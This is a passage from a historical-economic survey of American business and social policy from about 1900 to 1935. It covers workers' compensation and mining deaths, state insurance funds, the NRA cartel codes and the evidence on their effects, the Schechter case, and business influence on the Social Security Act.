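Both effects seem to have occurred. James Chelius studied deaths from machinery in 26 states from 1900 to 1940 and found that compensation laws reduced them. David Buffum repeated the analysis with more controls and, in some versions, found smaller reductions that were not statistically significant. In coal mining, Fishback studied 23 states from 1903 to 1930 and found that compensation laws were associated with a 28 per cent rise in the death rate. Buffum's figure was 19 per cent. A 20 per cent rise meant roughly one more death a year for every 965 miners.

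Better reporting may account for some of this. The rest probably comes from how miners were paid and supervised. They earned by the ton and worked mostly alone, often a long walk from any supervisor. A man who finished loading a car before he propped the roof earned more, and under the old system he would probably have received nothing if the roof fell. A factory foreman could watch sixty workers from a catwalk, but a mine foreman needed a day to visit that many, so paying the extra claims cost the company less than closer supervision.

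Fishback and Kantor are too confident in saying that miners were certainly no worse off because they had chosen to trade safety for earnings. They assume that a miner judged the risk of a roof fall accurately, and they leave out his widow's view of the trade. A better defence of compensation is that miners would have faced much the same problem under the alternative that unions had originally wanted. Laws weakening employers' legal defences were also associated with more deaths in the mines, 20 per cent more in Fishback's study and 25 per cent more in Buffum's.

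### Who would sell the insurance

Employers had to insure against their new obligations, and business split over who should sell the insurance. Unions wanted the state to be the only seller, because private insurers had paid out less than half of their liability premiums to workers. Insurers called a state monopoly socialism. Fishback and Kantor (2000) report in *The Fractious Disputes over State Insurance* that seven states created a monopoly fund and ten more set up a fund to compete with private companies.

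Employers backed whichever system looked cheaper. In Washington, lumber and mining firms, which had the most dangerous workplaces, dominated the commission that proposed a state monopoly on workers' compensation insurance in 1910. Other manufacturers feared that they would end up paying for the lumbermen's accidents, so the House divided the money into 47 separate funds, one for each class of industry. A Senate motion to substitute private insurance failed 18 to 22. Fishback and Kantor analyzed the votes and found that a legislator's record on other progressive laws mattered more than the interests in his district.

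In Ohio the insurers fought the state fund for six years, in the courts, at a referendum and through the 1914 governor's race, which their candidate won. They also tried to get workers the right to sue as well as collect benefits, hoping to sell employers insurance against the lawsuits. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association joined the unions in opposing that, because it wanted an end to lawsuits more than anything else in the law. After the Democrats returned to power, the legislature voted in February 1917 to shut private insurers out, by 118 to 2 in the House and 28 to 2 in the Senate.

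It is not clear that workers did better with a state fund. A 1919 study found that injured workers in Ohio waited an average of 37 days for their first payment, compared with 19 in Massachusetts, which had no fund. Private insurers' payouts were low partly because the law required them to hold reserves. The amount a worker received depended on the benefit scale, which states revised every few years. *The Political Economy of Workers' Compensation Benefit Levels, 1910-1930* found that employers in dangerous industries held the scales down, while unions and the commissions that administered the laws pushed them up. Employers had helped write the original laws but could not stop states from changing the terms.

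### Health insurance, 1915–1920

The American Association for Labor Legislation, a reform group led by Commons and other academic economists, had been one of the main advocates of compensation. In 1915 it turned to insurance against sickness, which put far more people out of work than accidents did. Its model bill covered workers earning under $1,200 a year and offered them medical care, two-thirds of their wages for up to 26 weeks, and $50 towards a funeral. Employers and workers would each pay two-fifths of the cost, and the state would pay the remaining fifth.

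The reformers expected to repeat their success, but employers' associations and the National Civic Federation opposed the bill. Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, denounced compulsory insurance as state interference in workers' lives, although New York's state federation supported it. Doctors, some of whom had been sympathetic at first, turned against it because they feared for their fees and independence. After America entered the war, opponents pointed out that the idea came from Germany. California's voters rejected an enabling amendment in November 1918 by 358,324 to 133,858. The New York Senate passed a bill in 1919, but Assembly leaders never let it come to a vote, and by 1920 the campaign was over.

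According to Aldrich, Fishback and Kantor's explanation is that only workers' compensation had the support of all the major interest groups. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the same groups reached a different conclusion about health insurance within a few years. Wage reductions can't be the reason, since employers could presumably have lowered wages to cover the cost of health insurance too.

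Insurers had the clearest motive. Compensation gave them a new market, while the health bill relied on non-profit funds. Its funeral benefit would also have competed with their existing business in industrial life insurance, small policies that mostly paid for burials. Two-thirds of the households in the federal survey had such a policy. The average policy paid $138, and in the late 1910s the companies paid out only 24 to 35 per cent of the premiums they collected.

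Union leaders had backed compensation after years of disappointment with liability laws. They had no comparable experience with sickness, and Gompers thought workers should win sickness benefits through their unions rather than from the state.

Employers had more reason to accept workers' compensation than health insurance, mainly because injured workers could sue them. An employer who helped defeat a compensation bill in 1911 would have kept paying rising premiums for liability insurance, and perhaps faced a harsher law like the one the Chicago unions got through the Illinois legislature. Nobody could sue him because a worker had caught pneumonia, so health insurance would have added a new cost without replacing an old one, and reformers had no harsher bill for him to avoid. The same was true of unemployment insurance and old-age pensions, which reformers also failed to win in these years.

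## Trade associations, the Swope Plan and the National Recovery Administration, 1920–1935

In September 1931, eleven years after the campaign for health insurance collapsed, General Electric's president, Gerard Swope, proposed that companies across American industry share the cost of pensions, life insurance and unemployment benefits with their workers. In return, companies would belong to trade associations, and Congress would change the antitrust laws to let those associations steady prices and output. Congress granted industry antitrust relief in June 1933 but did not enact the insurance plan.

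### Sharing information, 1917–1930

Manufacturers had tried this kind of cooperation during the First World War. The War Industries Board, the federal agency that directed war production, had too few staff to know every trade, so it negotiated supplies and prices with committees that the industries nominated. Many businessmen liked the arrangement because orders were plentiful and they could meet with competitors without being prosecuted. Kirat and Marty, in *From the First World War to the National Recovery Administration (1917-1935)*, argue that the war strengthened the case for managed competition, in which firms coordinate by exchanging information. Its advocates wanted to do for the whole economy what scientific management had done inside the factory.

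Herbert Hoover promoted a mild form of cooperation within industries as Secretary of Commerce from 1921 to 1928. His department published trade statistics and helped associations standardise their products. Makers of paving bricks, for example, agreed to cut the number of sizes from 66 to 11. Hoover thought firms that knew their industry's stocks and sales would be less likely to make more than they could sell.

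The same figures can hold a cartel together. Suppose ten sawmills agree to charge $50 for a load of timber. Each would gain by selling at $48 while the others kept to $50, so the agreement lasts only if the others can detect cheating. Daily reports of every sale, with the buyer's name, would reveal the cheat by the next morning, but a monthly average would not. The Supreme Court made roughly this distinction in two cases.

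| | Hardwood makers, 1921 | Maple flooring makers, 1925 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' share of national output | About a third | About 70 per cent |
| What members circulated | Each sale, with price and buyer | Summaries of past sales, without names |
| Who saw it | Members | Members, the trade press and the government |
| Meetings | Frequent, with warnings against overproduction | Regular, with no proof of talk about future prices |
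| Ruling | Illegal | Legal |

The flooring makers won although they controlled far more of their market, so the Court was judging the information competitors shared rather than their combined market power. The ruling was generous, because the flooring association also gave its members the average cost of each grade and a booklet of freight charges from Cadillac, Michigan. Members could add the two figures and all quote the same price.

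The Federal Trade Commission went a little further with trade practice conferences, where members of an industry met under its supervision and adopted rules against practices such as false labeling and secret rebates. The commission could enforce the rules that restated existing law, but the rest were voluntary. Many industries cared most about using the conferences to condemn selling below cost, and in 1930 the commission struck out many provisions that came too close to price-fixing. When the Depression arrived, an association could therefore tell its members what everyone had sold, but it could not lawfully stop a desperate member from cutting prices.

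### Swope's offer

Swope presented his plan to electrical manufacturers on 16 September 1931 in an address titled *Stabilization of Industry*, which TIME's *INDUSTRY* column summarised point by point. Every company with at least 50 employees and business in more than one state would have three years to join its industry's association. The associations would standardise accounts, exchange information on stabilising prices, and keep production in line with demand, supervised by a federal body such as the Federal Trade Commission. Companies with 25 or more shareholders in several states would have to publish their earnings every quarter, which many did not do at the time.

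For workers, he proposed four things:

- a workers' compensation law based on the best of the state laws
- life and disability insurance after two to five years' service, with the premium split equally and cover that continued if the worker changed industries
- a pension at 70, to which the company would add a dollar for every dollar the worker saved, up to $50 a year
- unemployment insurance on similar lines.

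A worker who saved the full $50 a year from age 40 would have had about $5,600 at 70 if the money earned 4 per cent, or roughly $58 a month over ten years. But $50 was a twentieth of the pay of someone earning $1,000 a year, and a fund started in 1931 would have had nothing to offer people who were already old or out of work.

Swope's own company, General Electric, had announced an unemployment fund in 1930, paid for jointly with its workers, that guaranteed $20 a week for ten weeks. A single company that takes on such costs risks losing orders to rivals that do not, and compulsory membership under his plan would have removed that risk. It is less clear why the plan also needed to control output, since workers' compensation laws had already imposed a common obligation on nearly all employers in a state without exempting anyone from antitrust law. Swope proposed to deal with foreign competition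 separately, through a tax deduction for exporters. Congress later showed that the insurance and the cartels did not depend on each other.

The president of the United States Chamber of Commerce and the head of the Pennsylvania Railroad welcomed the Swope Plan. Hoover, by then President, called it "the most gigantic proposal of monopoly ever made in history". *The Memoirs of Herbert Hoover* (1952) reprints the note he sent to his Attorney General, in which he wrote that nobody can stabilise prices without restricting production and protecting obsolete plants and bad managers. The Attorney General agreed that the plan was unconstitutional. Hoover had spent seven years encouraging trade associations, but his position was consistent, since he had wanted firms to share facts and set their own prices.

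The Chamber's members endorsed economic planning along these lines in a referendum at the end of 1931. According to Hoover, the Chamber's new president, Henry Harriman, urged him to recommend the plan to Congress. He wrote that Harriman returned in September 1932 and told him that Franklin Roosevelt had agreed to support the plan, and that if Hoover did not, many prominent businessmen would give their money and influence to Roosevelt. Hoover refused. He wrote his book after losing the election, calls the New Deal fascism in it, and cites no other witness to the conversation, so Roosevelt's alleged pledge needs better evidence.

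### From the thirty-hour bill to the Recovery Act

On 6 April 1933 the Senate voted 53 to 30 for a bill by Hugo Black of Alabama that would have barred from interstate trade any goods made by people who worked more than thirty hours a week. Black wanted to spread the available work among more people. Employers now faced a harsh alternative that had already passed one chamber. Roosevelt thought the bill too rigid and had his advisers prepare a substitute. Hugh Johnson, a retired general who had represented the Army on the War Industries Board, and Donald Richberg, a lawyer for the railroad unions, drafted the substitute with others, including lawyers for trade associations.

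The National Industrial Recovery Act, which Roosevelt signed on 16 June 1933, gave industry its exemption from antitrust law and, in return, gave unions Section 7(a), a guarantee of the right to organise. An encyclopedia entry, *National Industrial Recovery Act*, credits the section to the insistence of William Green, who had succeeded Gompers as president of the American Federation of Labor. The National Association of Manufacturers tried and failed to weaken the section. The Act's central idea was business-authored, though not all of its terms were, and for many employers the Act was also a strategic accommodation to escape Black's bill.

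Its defenders also had an economic argument. Phenomenal World's *The First New Deal* (2024) describes the Act's purpose as containing destructive competition and sales below cost. A steel mill short of orders will accept any price above its running costs. Its rivals match the price, and they all cut wages to survive. If wages fall across the country, workers buy less and orders fall again. Common minimum prices and wages might stop this cycle.

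Under the text of U.S. Congress' *National Industrial Recovery Act*, an industry acquired a code of fair competition in this way:

1. One or more trade associations drafted a code and applied to the President. They had to show that they truly represented the industry and did not unfairly restrict membership.
2. The National Recovery Administration (NRA), the agency that Roosevelt created under Johnson, held a hearing. Advisory boards for industry, labour and consumers commented on the draft, and other affected businesses had a right to speak.
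3. The President could approve the code if he found that it was not designed to promote monopoly or oppress small firms. He could attach conditions, or write a code himself for an industry that had abuses and no code.
4. The code then bound every firm in the industry, including those that had opposed it. Breaking it in interstate trade was a crime, with a fine of up to $500 for each day. Anyone who obeyed it was exempt from the antitrust laws.
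5. A code authority, a committee that usually consisted of the association's own leaders, collected reports and handled complaints.

Steps 4 and 5, in which the state lends an industry its power to compel, fit Stigler's account of regulation. Labour had a seat on fewer than one in ten code authorities, and consumers had seats on almost none. An NRA official normally attended meetings but could not vote. The arrangement would expire after two years unless Congress renewed it.

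Hannon (2010), in *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board*, reports that the NRA, with a staff of about 4,500, produced 546 codes and some 11,000 orders interpreting them. The codes covered around 22 million workers, and every code set minimum wages and maximum hours. Most also restrained prices, for example by forbidding sales below cost or by requiring each firm to file its price list and wait a few days before changing it. The waiting period had the same effect as the sawmills' daily reports, because rivals could match a price cut before it won any orders. A smaller number of codes limited how long machines could run or restricted the building of new plant.

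Criminal cases were slow, so Johnson relied on public pressure. Firms that complied could display a blue eagle. Taylor's *Buy Now! Buy Here!* describes how officials urged consumers to shop where they saw it and in effect to boycott firms without it. From August 1933 the government also bought only from firms that complied.

Swope wanted industry to have more self-government than the NRA allowed. In late 1933, TIME's *RECOVERY* column reported, he proposed transferring control of the NRA from the government to industry. Each association would elect executives to run its code, government agents would sit with them as a minority, and a national chamber of commerce and industry would supervise them all. Labour had no place in the hierarchy. Green answered that Americans could not give such power to the managers who had failed to relieve unemployment, and the NRA's own Consumers' Advisory Board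 objected that no one party in industry should dominate the others. The proposal went no further.

### Cotton textiles, code number one

The cotton mills had the first code because their trade association already wanted to limit mill hours. The industry had too many looms, and many southern mills ran them day and night. The Cotton-Textile Institute, founded in 1926, had tried to persuade its members to shorten their hours, but mills that refused could take business from those that agreed.

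Its code limited mills to two shifts of 40 hours a week, so no loom could run more than 80 hours. This cut the possible output of each machine by 27 per cent in a mill that had been running two 55-hour shifts. A mill that worked only by day gave up less. The code also banned the employment of children under 16 and set a minimum wage of $12 a week in the South and $13 in the North.

Johnson had said on the radio that unskilled workers should get $14.40 for 32 hours, or 45 cents an hour. The southern minimum of $12 for 40 hours came to 30 cents an hour. TIME reported that none of the other codes then reaching Johnson met his standard either. Still, 30 cents was a substantial raise for many southern mill hands.

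Roosevelt approved the code on 9 July 1933, and the mills had until 17 July to prepare. About 23 per cent of the industry had not signed and would, in the magazine's words, have to agree or be forced in. Roosevelt's approval was to lapse after four months unless he renewed it. The applicants accepted some other conditions but asked him to withdraw this one, and he withdrew it in *Executive Order 6206-A* (1933) on 16 July. The mill owners had removed the government's easiest way of reconsidering the code, although the Act still allowed the President to cancel or modify it.

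Demand fell in the autumn, and the code authority asked for shorter machine hours. The NRA's *Codes of Fair Competition* lists further limits in early 1934 for carded yarn, wide bed sheeting, fine goods and printing machines. In the summer of 1934 the industry cut its hours by a quarter for twelve weeks, which left owners with less unsold cloth pushing down their prices. A loom that had run 80 hours a week could now run 60, and a minimum-rate worker whose week fell to 30 hours took home $9 instead of $12.

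Workers also complained that mills were making each person tend more machines to recover the cost of the minimum wage, a practice they called the stretch-out. A special board handled these complaints but passed many back to the industry. In September 1934 about 400,000 textile workers went on strike, in one of the largest stoppages the country had seen. The union called off the strike after three weeks, having won little, and many mills refused to rehire strikers.

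### What the codes did to prices and output

Economists have since used the codes as an experiment, because cartels are usually secret but these had to publish their rules. Taylor (2002), in *The Output Effects of Government Sponsored Cartels During the New Deal*, tested whether a cartel might expand output by making its industry more efficient. He found that the Act reduced manufacturing output, as standard cartel theory predicts.

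Taylor (2007), in *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance*, followed 66 industries month by month and found that output grew significantly more slowly when a code was in force. Industries with complex codes restricted output more successfully than those with simple ones, which may have been because detailed rules closed loopholes. For instance, a ban on selling below cost has little effect unless the code defines cost, and a firm that cannot cut its price can still offer free delivery. Schuldt and Taylor (2018), in *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance*, found that industries that already had a trade association were better at cutting output or raising prices than those without one, apparently because their firms had practiced cooperating in the 1920s.

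However, industries with complex codes and old associations may have differed in other ways. They were probably more concentrated to begin with, and firms in concentrated industries find it easier to collude under any law. Studies of individual plants avoid part of this problem.

Cement is heavy and expensive to ship, so a plant competes mainly with its nearest neighbour. In a competitive market, a plant's price should depend partly on its neighbour's costs. If the neighbour's coal becomes more expensive, it raises its price, and the plant can raise its own a little without losing customers. Under a cartel this link should disappear, because both plants charge what the industry has agreed. In *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013) examined plant records from 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935 and found the link before the codes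 took effect but not after.

The evidence from the macaroni industry is more mixed. Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, found that the gap between price and cost did not change after the Act, so manufacturers were not visibly richer. But prices varied less from plant to plant and responded less to changes in cost, both signs that firms had stopped competing on price. One explanation is that the codes raised both wages and prices, leaving the margin unchanged. In that case, shoppers paid more and any gain went to workers.

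The years covered by the plant records make these findings somewhat stronger. The codes were in force for less than half of 1933 and ended in May 1935, so any effect visible in the annual figures is likely to have been larger while the codes were in force, unless firms kept colluding out of habit.

### Did the codes slow the recovery?

Evidence on individual industries cannot show what happened to the economy as a whole. In 2004 the economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argued that New Deal policy was the main reason the Depression lasted so long. Private working hours were 27 per cent below their long-run trend in 1933 and still 21 per cent below it in 1939, although the money supply, productivity and the banks had recovered. In Cole and Ohanian's model, the government lets firms collude only if they pay high wages. Workers who already have jobs bargain for a share of the cartel's profits,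 and firms hire fewer people at the higher wage. In the model, the policy accounted for about 60 per cent of the gap between actual output and trend.

In Cole and Ohanian's model, high wages harmed the economy more than high prices did. They found that cartels without the link to wages would have done much less harm.

Gauti Eggertsson replied in 2012 that the same policies could have helped, because interest rates were close to zero and prices had been falling. Someone who borrows at zero when he expects prices to fall by 5 per cent a year expects to repay dollars worth about 5 per cent more, so the loan has a real cost of about 5 per cent. If he expects prices to rise by 3 per cent instead, the real cost is about minus 3 per cent, and he has a reason to borrow and spend now. A central bank would normally get this effect by cutting its interest rate, but it has little room to do so when the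 rate is already near zero. On this argument, anything that made people expect prices to rise was good for output, even a law that helped firms to raise them.

Taylor's results do not refute this. He compared industries and months with and without codes, but a fall in the real cost of borrowing would have helped all industries at once, and a comparison between industries cannot detect that. The timing is a bigger problem for Eggertsson. Industrial production rose by more than half between March and July 1933, before the first code took effect, and fell by about a fifth between July and November as codes spread. Some of the early rise came from firms stocking up before wages went up, and Roosevelt's break with the gold standard in April gave people a separate reason to expect higher prices. France offers a second test, because it too had left gold and prices were rising when its government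 introduced a forty-hour week industry by industry from 1936. In 2017 Jérémie Cohen-Setton, Joshua Hausman and Johannes Wieland found that output fell where the law applied.

Cole and Ohanian have trouble explaining the later 1930s, because the codes ended in 1935 and their model depends on the policy continuing. As evidence that it did, they cite weak antitrust enforcement and stronger unions. But *The Behavior of the Labor Market*, by Neumann, Taylor and Taylor, treats the 22 months from May 1935 to April 1937 as relatively free of intervention in product and labour markets. Industrial production rose by more than a third in that period, which suggests that ending the codes helped, though so did gold flowing in from Europe and a large bonus payment to war veterans. The codes probably held back output in the industries they covered, but it is much less certain that they explain most of the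 slow recovery.

### The Darrow board and the small firms

Small manufacturers complained the loudest about minimum prices in the codes. A little-known tyre company might charge $9 for a tyre when a well-known brand cost $10, because nobody would buy its tyres at the same price. A code minimum of $10 would take away its only selling point. Senators Gerald Nye and William Borah took up the cause, and in March 1934 Roosevelt created a board to investigate whether the codes promoted monopoly or oppressed small enterprises.

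Roosevelt chose Clarence Darrow, the country's best-known defence lawyer, then nearly 77, to head the review board. Johnson, who had suggested Darrow, expected the board to report to the NRA and told him "I am the big cheese here". Darrow went to Roosevelt and got permission to report to him directly. In under four months the board held 57 hearings and looked into 3,375 complaints about 34 codes. That was only about one code in sixteen, but Hannon notes that those industries employed over half of all workers under codes.

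The board's scathing reports concluded that nearly every code it examined had given the stronger interests a chance to take control of their industry or extend the control they had. Film makers and exhibitors had sent more complaints than any other trade, and the board found that the big film companies oppressed the small ones.

Roosevelt held the first report back for more than two weeks while Johnson wrote a reply. Johnson called the report the most superficial and inaccurate document he had ever seen, and complained that the board had passed judgment after a few hours on codes his staff had negotiated for weeks. He said that anyone could have announced in general terms that monopoly existed, and that he had wanted specific evils he could correct.

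Johnson had an obvious interest in saying so, but John Sinclair, a banker on the board, made much the same criticism. He refused to sign the report, objecting that the board had no trained staff to analyse the evidence and had heard mainly one side. Darrow then weakened his own position by signing a supplementary report, written by another member, which argued that the choice was between government-supported monopoly and socialised ownership. Darrow later said the supplementary report had no more to do with the board's report than a chapter from St Luke, but Johnson used it against the board.

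The Brookings Institution, a research organisation that studied the NRA in detail, thought the board was badly equipped to gather facts but considered its existence very important because it kept the problem in public view. That verdict is fair, since the board showed that many small firms felt injured but did not show how many the codes had ruined.

Small firms were also divided over the codes. In April 1934 a New Jersey court fined Jacob Maged, an immigrant tailor, $100 and sentenced him to thirty days in jail for pressing a suit for 35 cents when the code minimum was 40. He served three days. The minimum price in that trade protected other small cleaners, not a trust, and many independent shopkeepers wanted codes that would stop chain stores from underselling them. Some small manufacturers could charge low prices because they paid their workers less than anyone else, a practice the minimum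 wage was meant to end. Darrow told the Senate in 1935 that a small business could survive only by charging less than a big one, but he did not say how much of the difference came from lower wages.

### Schechter, and what outlived the codes

By 1935 many firms were ignoring the codes. Johnson, whose drinking and outbursts had become a problem, had resigned the previous September. Roosevelt asked Congress to renew the Act, which would otherwise expire in mid-June.

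The Supreme Court settled the matter on 27 May 1935, when it unanimously threw out the convictions of the Schechter brothers, who ran kosher poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. A federal jury had convicted them on eighteen counts of violating the Live Poultry Code for the New York area and one of conspiracy. The charges included paying less than the minimum wage, letting customers choose individual birds, and selling an unfit chicken. Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *The New Deal* reprints Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes's opinion for the Court.

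Hughes gave two reasons. The first was that Congress had handed over its power to make laws without setting any real standard for its use. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case, the findings the President had to make before approving a code mainly concerned whether the association was representative and whether the code promoted monopoly. They left open almost everything a code might contain. The government had argued that industries knew their own problems best, and Hughes answered that letting trade associations write laws for their members was unknown to American law. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, who had been more willing than his colleagues to let Congress delegate, agreed with Hughes and called this "delegation running riot".

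The other reason was that the Schechters' business was local. Nearly all the live poultry sold in New York came from other states, but the Court held that its interstate journey ended at the slaughterhouse, and that Congress could not regulate the wages of the people who killed it there.

Some industries tried to keep their codes. A coal Act of August 1935 taxed every producer at 15 per cent and refunded nine-tenths of the tax to those who joined a new code with minimum prices. The Court struck that law down in 1936, and Congress passed another in 1937. The oil states agreed to limit production. Independent shopkeepers won federal laws in 1936 and 1937 that limited the discounts chain stores could demand and let manufacturers set retail prices. The investment bankers' code led to a system of self-regulation that still exists. A federal law of 1938 restored minimum wages, maximum hours and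 the ban on child labour for much of industry.

Labour rights lasted longest, although Section 7(a) had worked badly. It barred employers from forcing workers to join company unions, which employers set up and controlled, but it still allowed such unions, and Johnson and Richberg interpreted it in a way that let company unions bargain. The National Labor Board, created in August 1933 under Senator Robert Wagner of New York, could hold hearings and elections but could not punish anyone. Weirton Steel refused to let the board hold an election there that December. Workers lost 16.9 million working days to strikes and lockouts in 1933 and 19.6 million in 1934, according to Labor Department figures that Hoover reproduces.

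Wagner concluded that the right to organise needed its own law and agency. His National Labor Relations Act, which Roosevelt signed on 5 July 1935, kept the wording of Section 7(a) almost unchanged. It also banned company unions, required employers to bargain with whichever union a majority of workers chose, and created a National Labor Relations Board whose orders the federal courts could enforce. The Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers fought the Act, and many companies ignored it until the Supreme Court upheld it in April 1937. Hoover complained that the board acted as judge, jury and prosecutor. The National Civic Federation had hoped to deal with conservative union leaders of its own choosing, but the Act took that choice away from employers. Union membership more than doubled between 1933 and 1940. In 1938 Swope's General Electric signed a national agreement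 with the United Electrical Workers, a union that had not existed when he proposed his plan.

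## Business executives and the Social Security Act, 1934–1950

Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act on 14 August 1935, six weeks after the Wagner Act. It created a federal old-age pension, induced the states to insure workers against unemployment, and helped them pay relief to poor old people and to children without a breadwinner. Officials and academics wrote it with advice from executives at General Electric, Standard Oil and Kodak. Scholars still disagree about whether large employers helped make the law or merely tolerated it.

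### Five employers on a council of 23

In June 1934 Roosevelt set up the Committee on Economic Security, five senior officials headed by Frances Perkins, the Secretary of Labor. He gave it until 1 December to report. Edwin Witte, a Wisconsin economist who had studied under Commons, ran its staff. An Advisory Council of 23 people included five employers: Swope; Walter Teagle of Standard Oil of New Jersey; Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak; Morris Leeds, who ran an instrument company in Philadelphia; and Sam Lewisohn of Miami Copper.

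All five attended on 15 November, barely two weeks before the deadline, according to the Committee on Economic Security's *Minutes of Meetings* (1934). The political scientists Hacker and Pierson argue in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that the drafters had finished most of their work by then and that the council existed largely for public relations. The council grew so frustrated that it issued its own report against the Committee's wishes.

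Businessmen also had access to the Committee on Economic Security through its staff. Bryce Stewart, who studied unemployment insurance for the Committee, headed Industrial Relations Counselors, a research firm with links to the Rockefellers. In November the Committee put the secretary of the Commerce Department's business council on its technical board (Committee on Economic Security 1934).

Most of organised business opposed the bill. Folsom later guessed that only about 5 per cent of employers favoured anything like it, and he thought Roosevelt was lucky to find five for the council. The National Association of Manufacturers opposed it throughout. Henry Harriman of the Chamber of Commerce tried to negotiate, but the Chamber's members rejected his approach in May 1935. Time's *Chamber Rebellion* reported that Roosevelt promptly received the Commerce Department's council, which included Swope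 and AT&T's Walter Gifford and pledged almost unqualified support for the New Deal.

Seven months earlier Robert Lund, chairman of the manufacturers' association, had told a private meeting that nearly all members of that council considered unemployment insurance unsound but were inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in". He asked his listeners not to repeat it. Lund wanted the council members to fight unemployment insurance, so he may have exaggerated their private doubts, but he had little reason to invent them.

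### Townsend, Long and the unemployed

Francis Townsend, an elderly California doctor, proposed in 1933 that the government pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who retired and spent the money within thirty days. About ten million Americans were over 60, so if all of them had enrolled, the plan would have cost some $24 billion a year, around half the national income. Townsend clubs nevertheless spread across the country and collected millions of signatures. Senator Huey Long of Louisiana promised to cap large fortunes and guarantee every family an income. Groups of unemployed workers backed a bill by Ernest Lundeen of Minnesota that would have paid the unemployed the local wage for as long as they were out of work, and the House Labor Committee endorsed it.

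None of these plans came close to a majority. In April 1935 the House rejected a version of Townsend's by 206 to 56 and Lundeen's by 204 to 52, then passed the administration's bill by 372 to 33. Employers could not have known this in 1934, and the votes probably understate the pressure. The bill offered federal money for means-tested state pensions, known as old-age assistance, and voters stirred up by Townsend could have pushed those payments up year after year. Some of Perkins's cabinet colleagues hesitated over a contributory pension until its designers showed them charts in which it gradually made old-age assistance unnecessary. Witte won over wavering senators by telling them that the alternative would be worse.

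### Payroll taxes and layoffs

A tax on the first $3,000 of a worker's yearly wages funded the old-age pension. From 1937 employer and worker would each pay 1 per cent, rising to 3 per cent each by 1949. Roosevelt insisted on contributions, and his Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, raised the rates in the Committee's plan so that the scheme would never need other taxes. Roosevelt later gave a political reason for the contributions: with them in place, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

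In the early years, pensions were only loosely tied to contributions. Under the 1935 formula, a worker who was 60 when the tax began and earned $1,000 a year would have paid $60 by the start of 1942, and his employer another $60. His pension would have been about $16.70 a month, so he would have received the combined $120 back in a little over seven months.

No member of the Advisory Council invented this. Hacker and Pierson acknowledge that company pension plans and commercial insurance shaped the drafters' ideas, since America had few other models, and that the Treasury's wish not to alarm business affected the timing of the taxes.

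States feared that if they taxed employers to pay unemployment benefits, those employers would move to states that did not. Hacker and Pierson call this influence the structural power of business, which employers had even without lobbying. They contrast it with instrumental power, which comes from campaign money, contacts and lobbying. Before the Depression no state had passed unemployment insurance, and in 1929 only about 1,000 old people nationwide were drawing state pensions.

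In 1933 Paul Raushenbush and Elizabeth Brandeis, a married couple who were both economists in Wisconsin, devised a way to address this fear. The federal government would tax payrolls in every state, at 3 per cent from 1938, and waive up to nine-tenths of the tax if the employer's state had its own unemployment scheme. A company with a payroll of $1 million, for example, would owe $30,000 in federal tax without a state scheme and as little as $3,000 with one.

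| | State has no scheme | State charges every employer 2.7% | State charges a steady employer 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to Washington | $30,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Paid to the state's fund | Nothing | $27,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $30,000 | $30,000 | $13,000 |

A state without a scheme saved its employers nothing and gave up the money, so by 1937 every state had one.

The last column shows experience rating, under which an employer who lays off few workers pays a lower rate. Commons had taken the idea from workers' compensation, where dangerous workplaces paid higher premiums, and Wisconsin wrote it into its pioneering law of 1932. Unions generally preferred a single pooled rate. The House removed experience rating from the bill, and the Senate restored it at the urging of Robert La Follette of Wisconsin. Folsom and many other employers also favoured it. This was the provision where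 business got most of what it wanted, though reformers had written it. It also let some of the old competition between states return. During the 1940s states cut their average rates far below 2.7 per cent, and an employer could lower its own rate by contesting the claims of people it had laid off.

The executives lost on two other points. They and a majority of the council wanted the federal government to collect the whole tax and make grants to states that met federal standards. The Committee rejected this plan because it doubted that the courts would uphold it or that Congress would pass it. The executives wanted more federal control than the administration did, perhaps because large companies had plants in many states. All five also voted to make workers contribute to unemployment insurance, and the Committee rejected that too.

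### Farm and domestic workers

The Committee's plan covered farm and domestic workers, but the Act left them out, which excluded three-fifths of black workers from coverage. Hacker and Pierson connect the exclusion to southern Democrats, who held many senior committee posts in Congress and represented planters who did not want federal money to weaken their control over black sharecroppers.

Officials gave practical reasons for excluding farm and domestic workers from the Social Security Act. Witte told the House Ways and Means Committee that covering domestic servants would probably require a system of stamps. The Social Security Administration's *Statements Giving Reasons Why Certain Groups Were Excluded From Social Security Act* reprints his testimony. Morgenthau asked the same committee to drop both groups, saying the Treasury could not collect the tax from so many small employers. The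 historian Larry DeWitt argued in 2010 that the exclusion came from the Treasury, and pointed out that about three-quarters of the excluded workers were white.

Both motives may have contributed, and the exclusion alone is not enough to distinguish them. The southern influence is much clearer in old-age assistance. Congress removed the requirement that a state's pensions provide a decent living and left the amounts to local officials, and the difficulty of collecting taxes cannot explain that change.

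### The Clark amendment

Senator Bennett Clark of Missouri proposed letting a company stay out of the federal old-age program if its own plan was at least as generous to workers and cost the employer at least as much as the tax would have. Walter Forster, whose insurance brokerage arranged company pensions, led the lobbying for this exemption. His side listed more than 100 supporting employers, including Gulf Oil and the Borden Company.

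The administration thought the amendment would wreck the scheme. The Social Security Administration's *The Clark Amendment* explains that prosperous companies would have left and poorer ones stayed, so the fund would have kept its costliest members and lost much of its income. Companies with young workers would also have had reason to leave, because a private plan for 25-year-olds is cheap when the money has forty years to earn interest, while companies with many men near 65 would gladly have left them to the government. Employees would also have lost credits that they could carry from job to job. Some companies saw that loss as an advantage, since a worker who would forfeit his pension is less likely to leave.

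The amendment failed on a tie in the Finance Committee, then passed the full Senate on 19 June by 51 to 35. Eight of the Finance Committee's Democrats voted for it. The House would not accept it, and Roosevelt pressed the House leaders to hold firm. By mid-July the two chambers had settled everything except the amendment. Three lawyers, including the Committee's Thomas Eliot, spent two weeks trying to write a version that sham pension plans could not exploit, and gave up. The Senate then passed the bill on a promise that the lawyers would try again in the next session.

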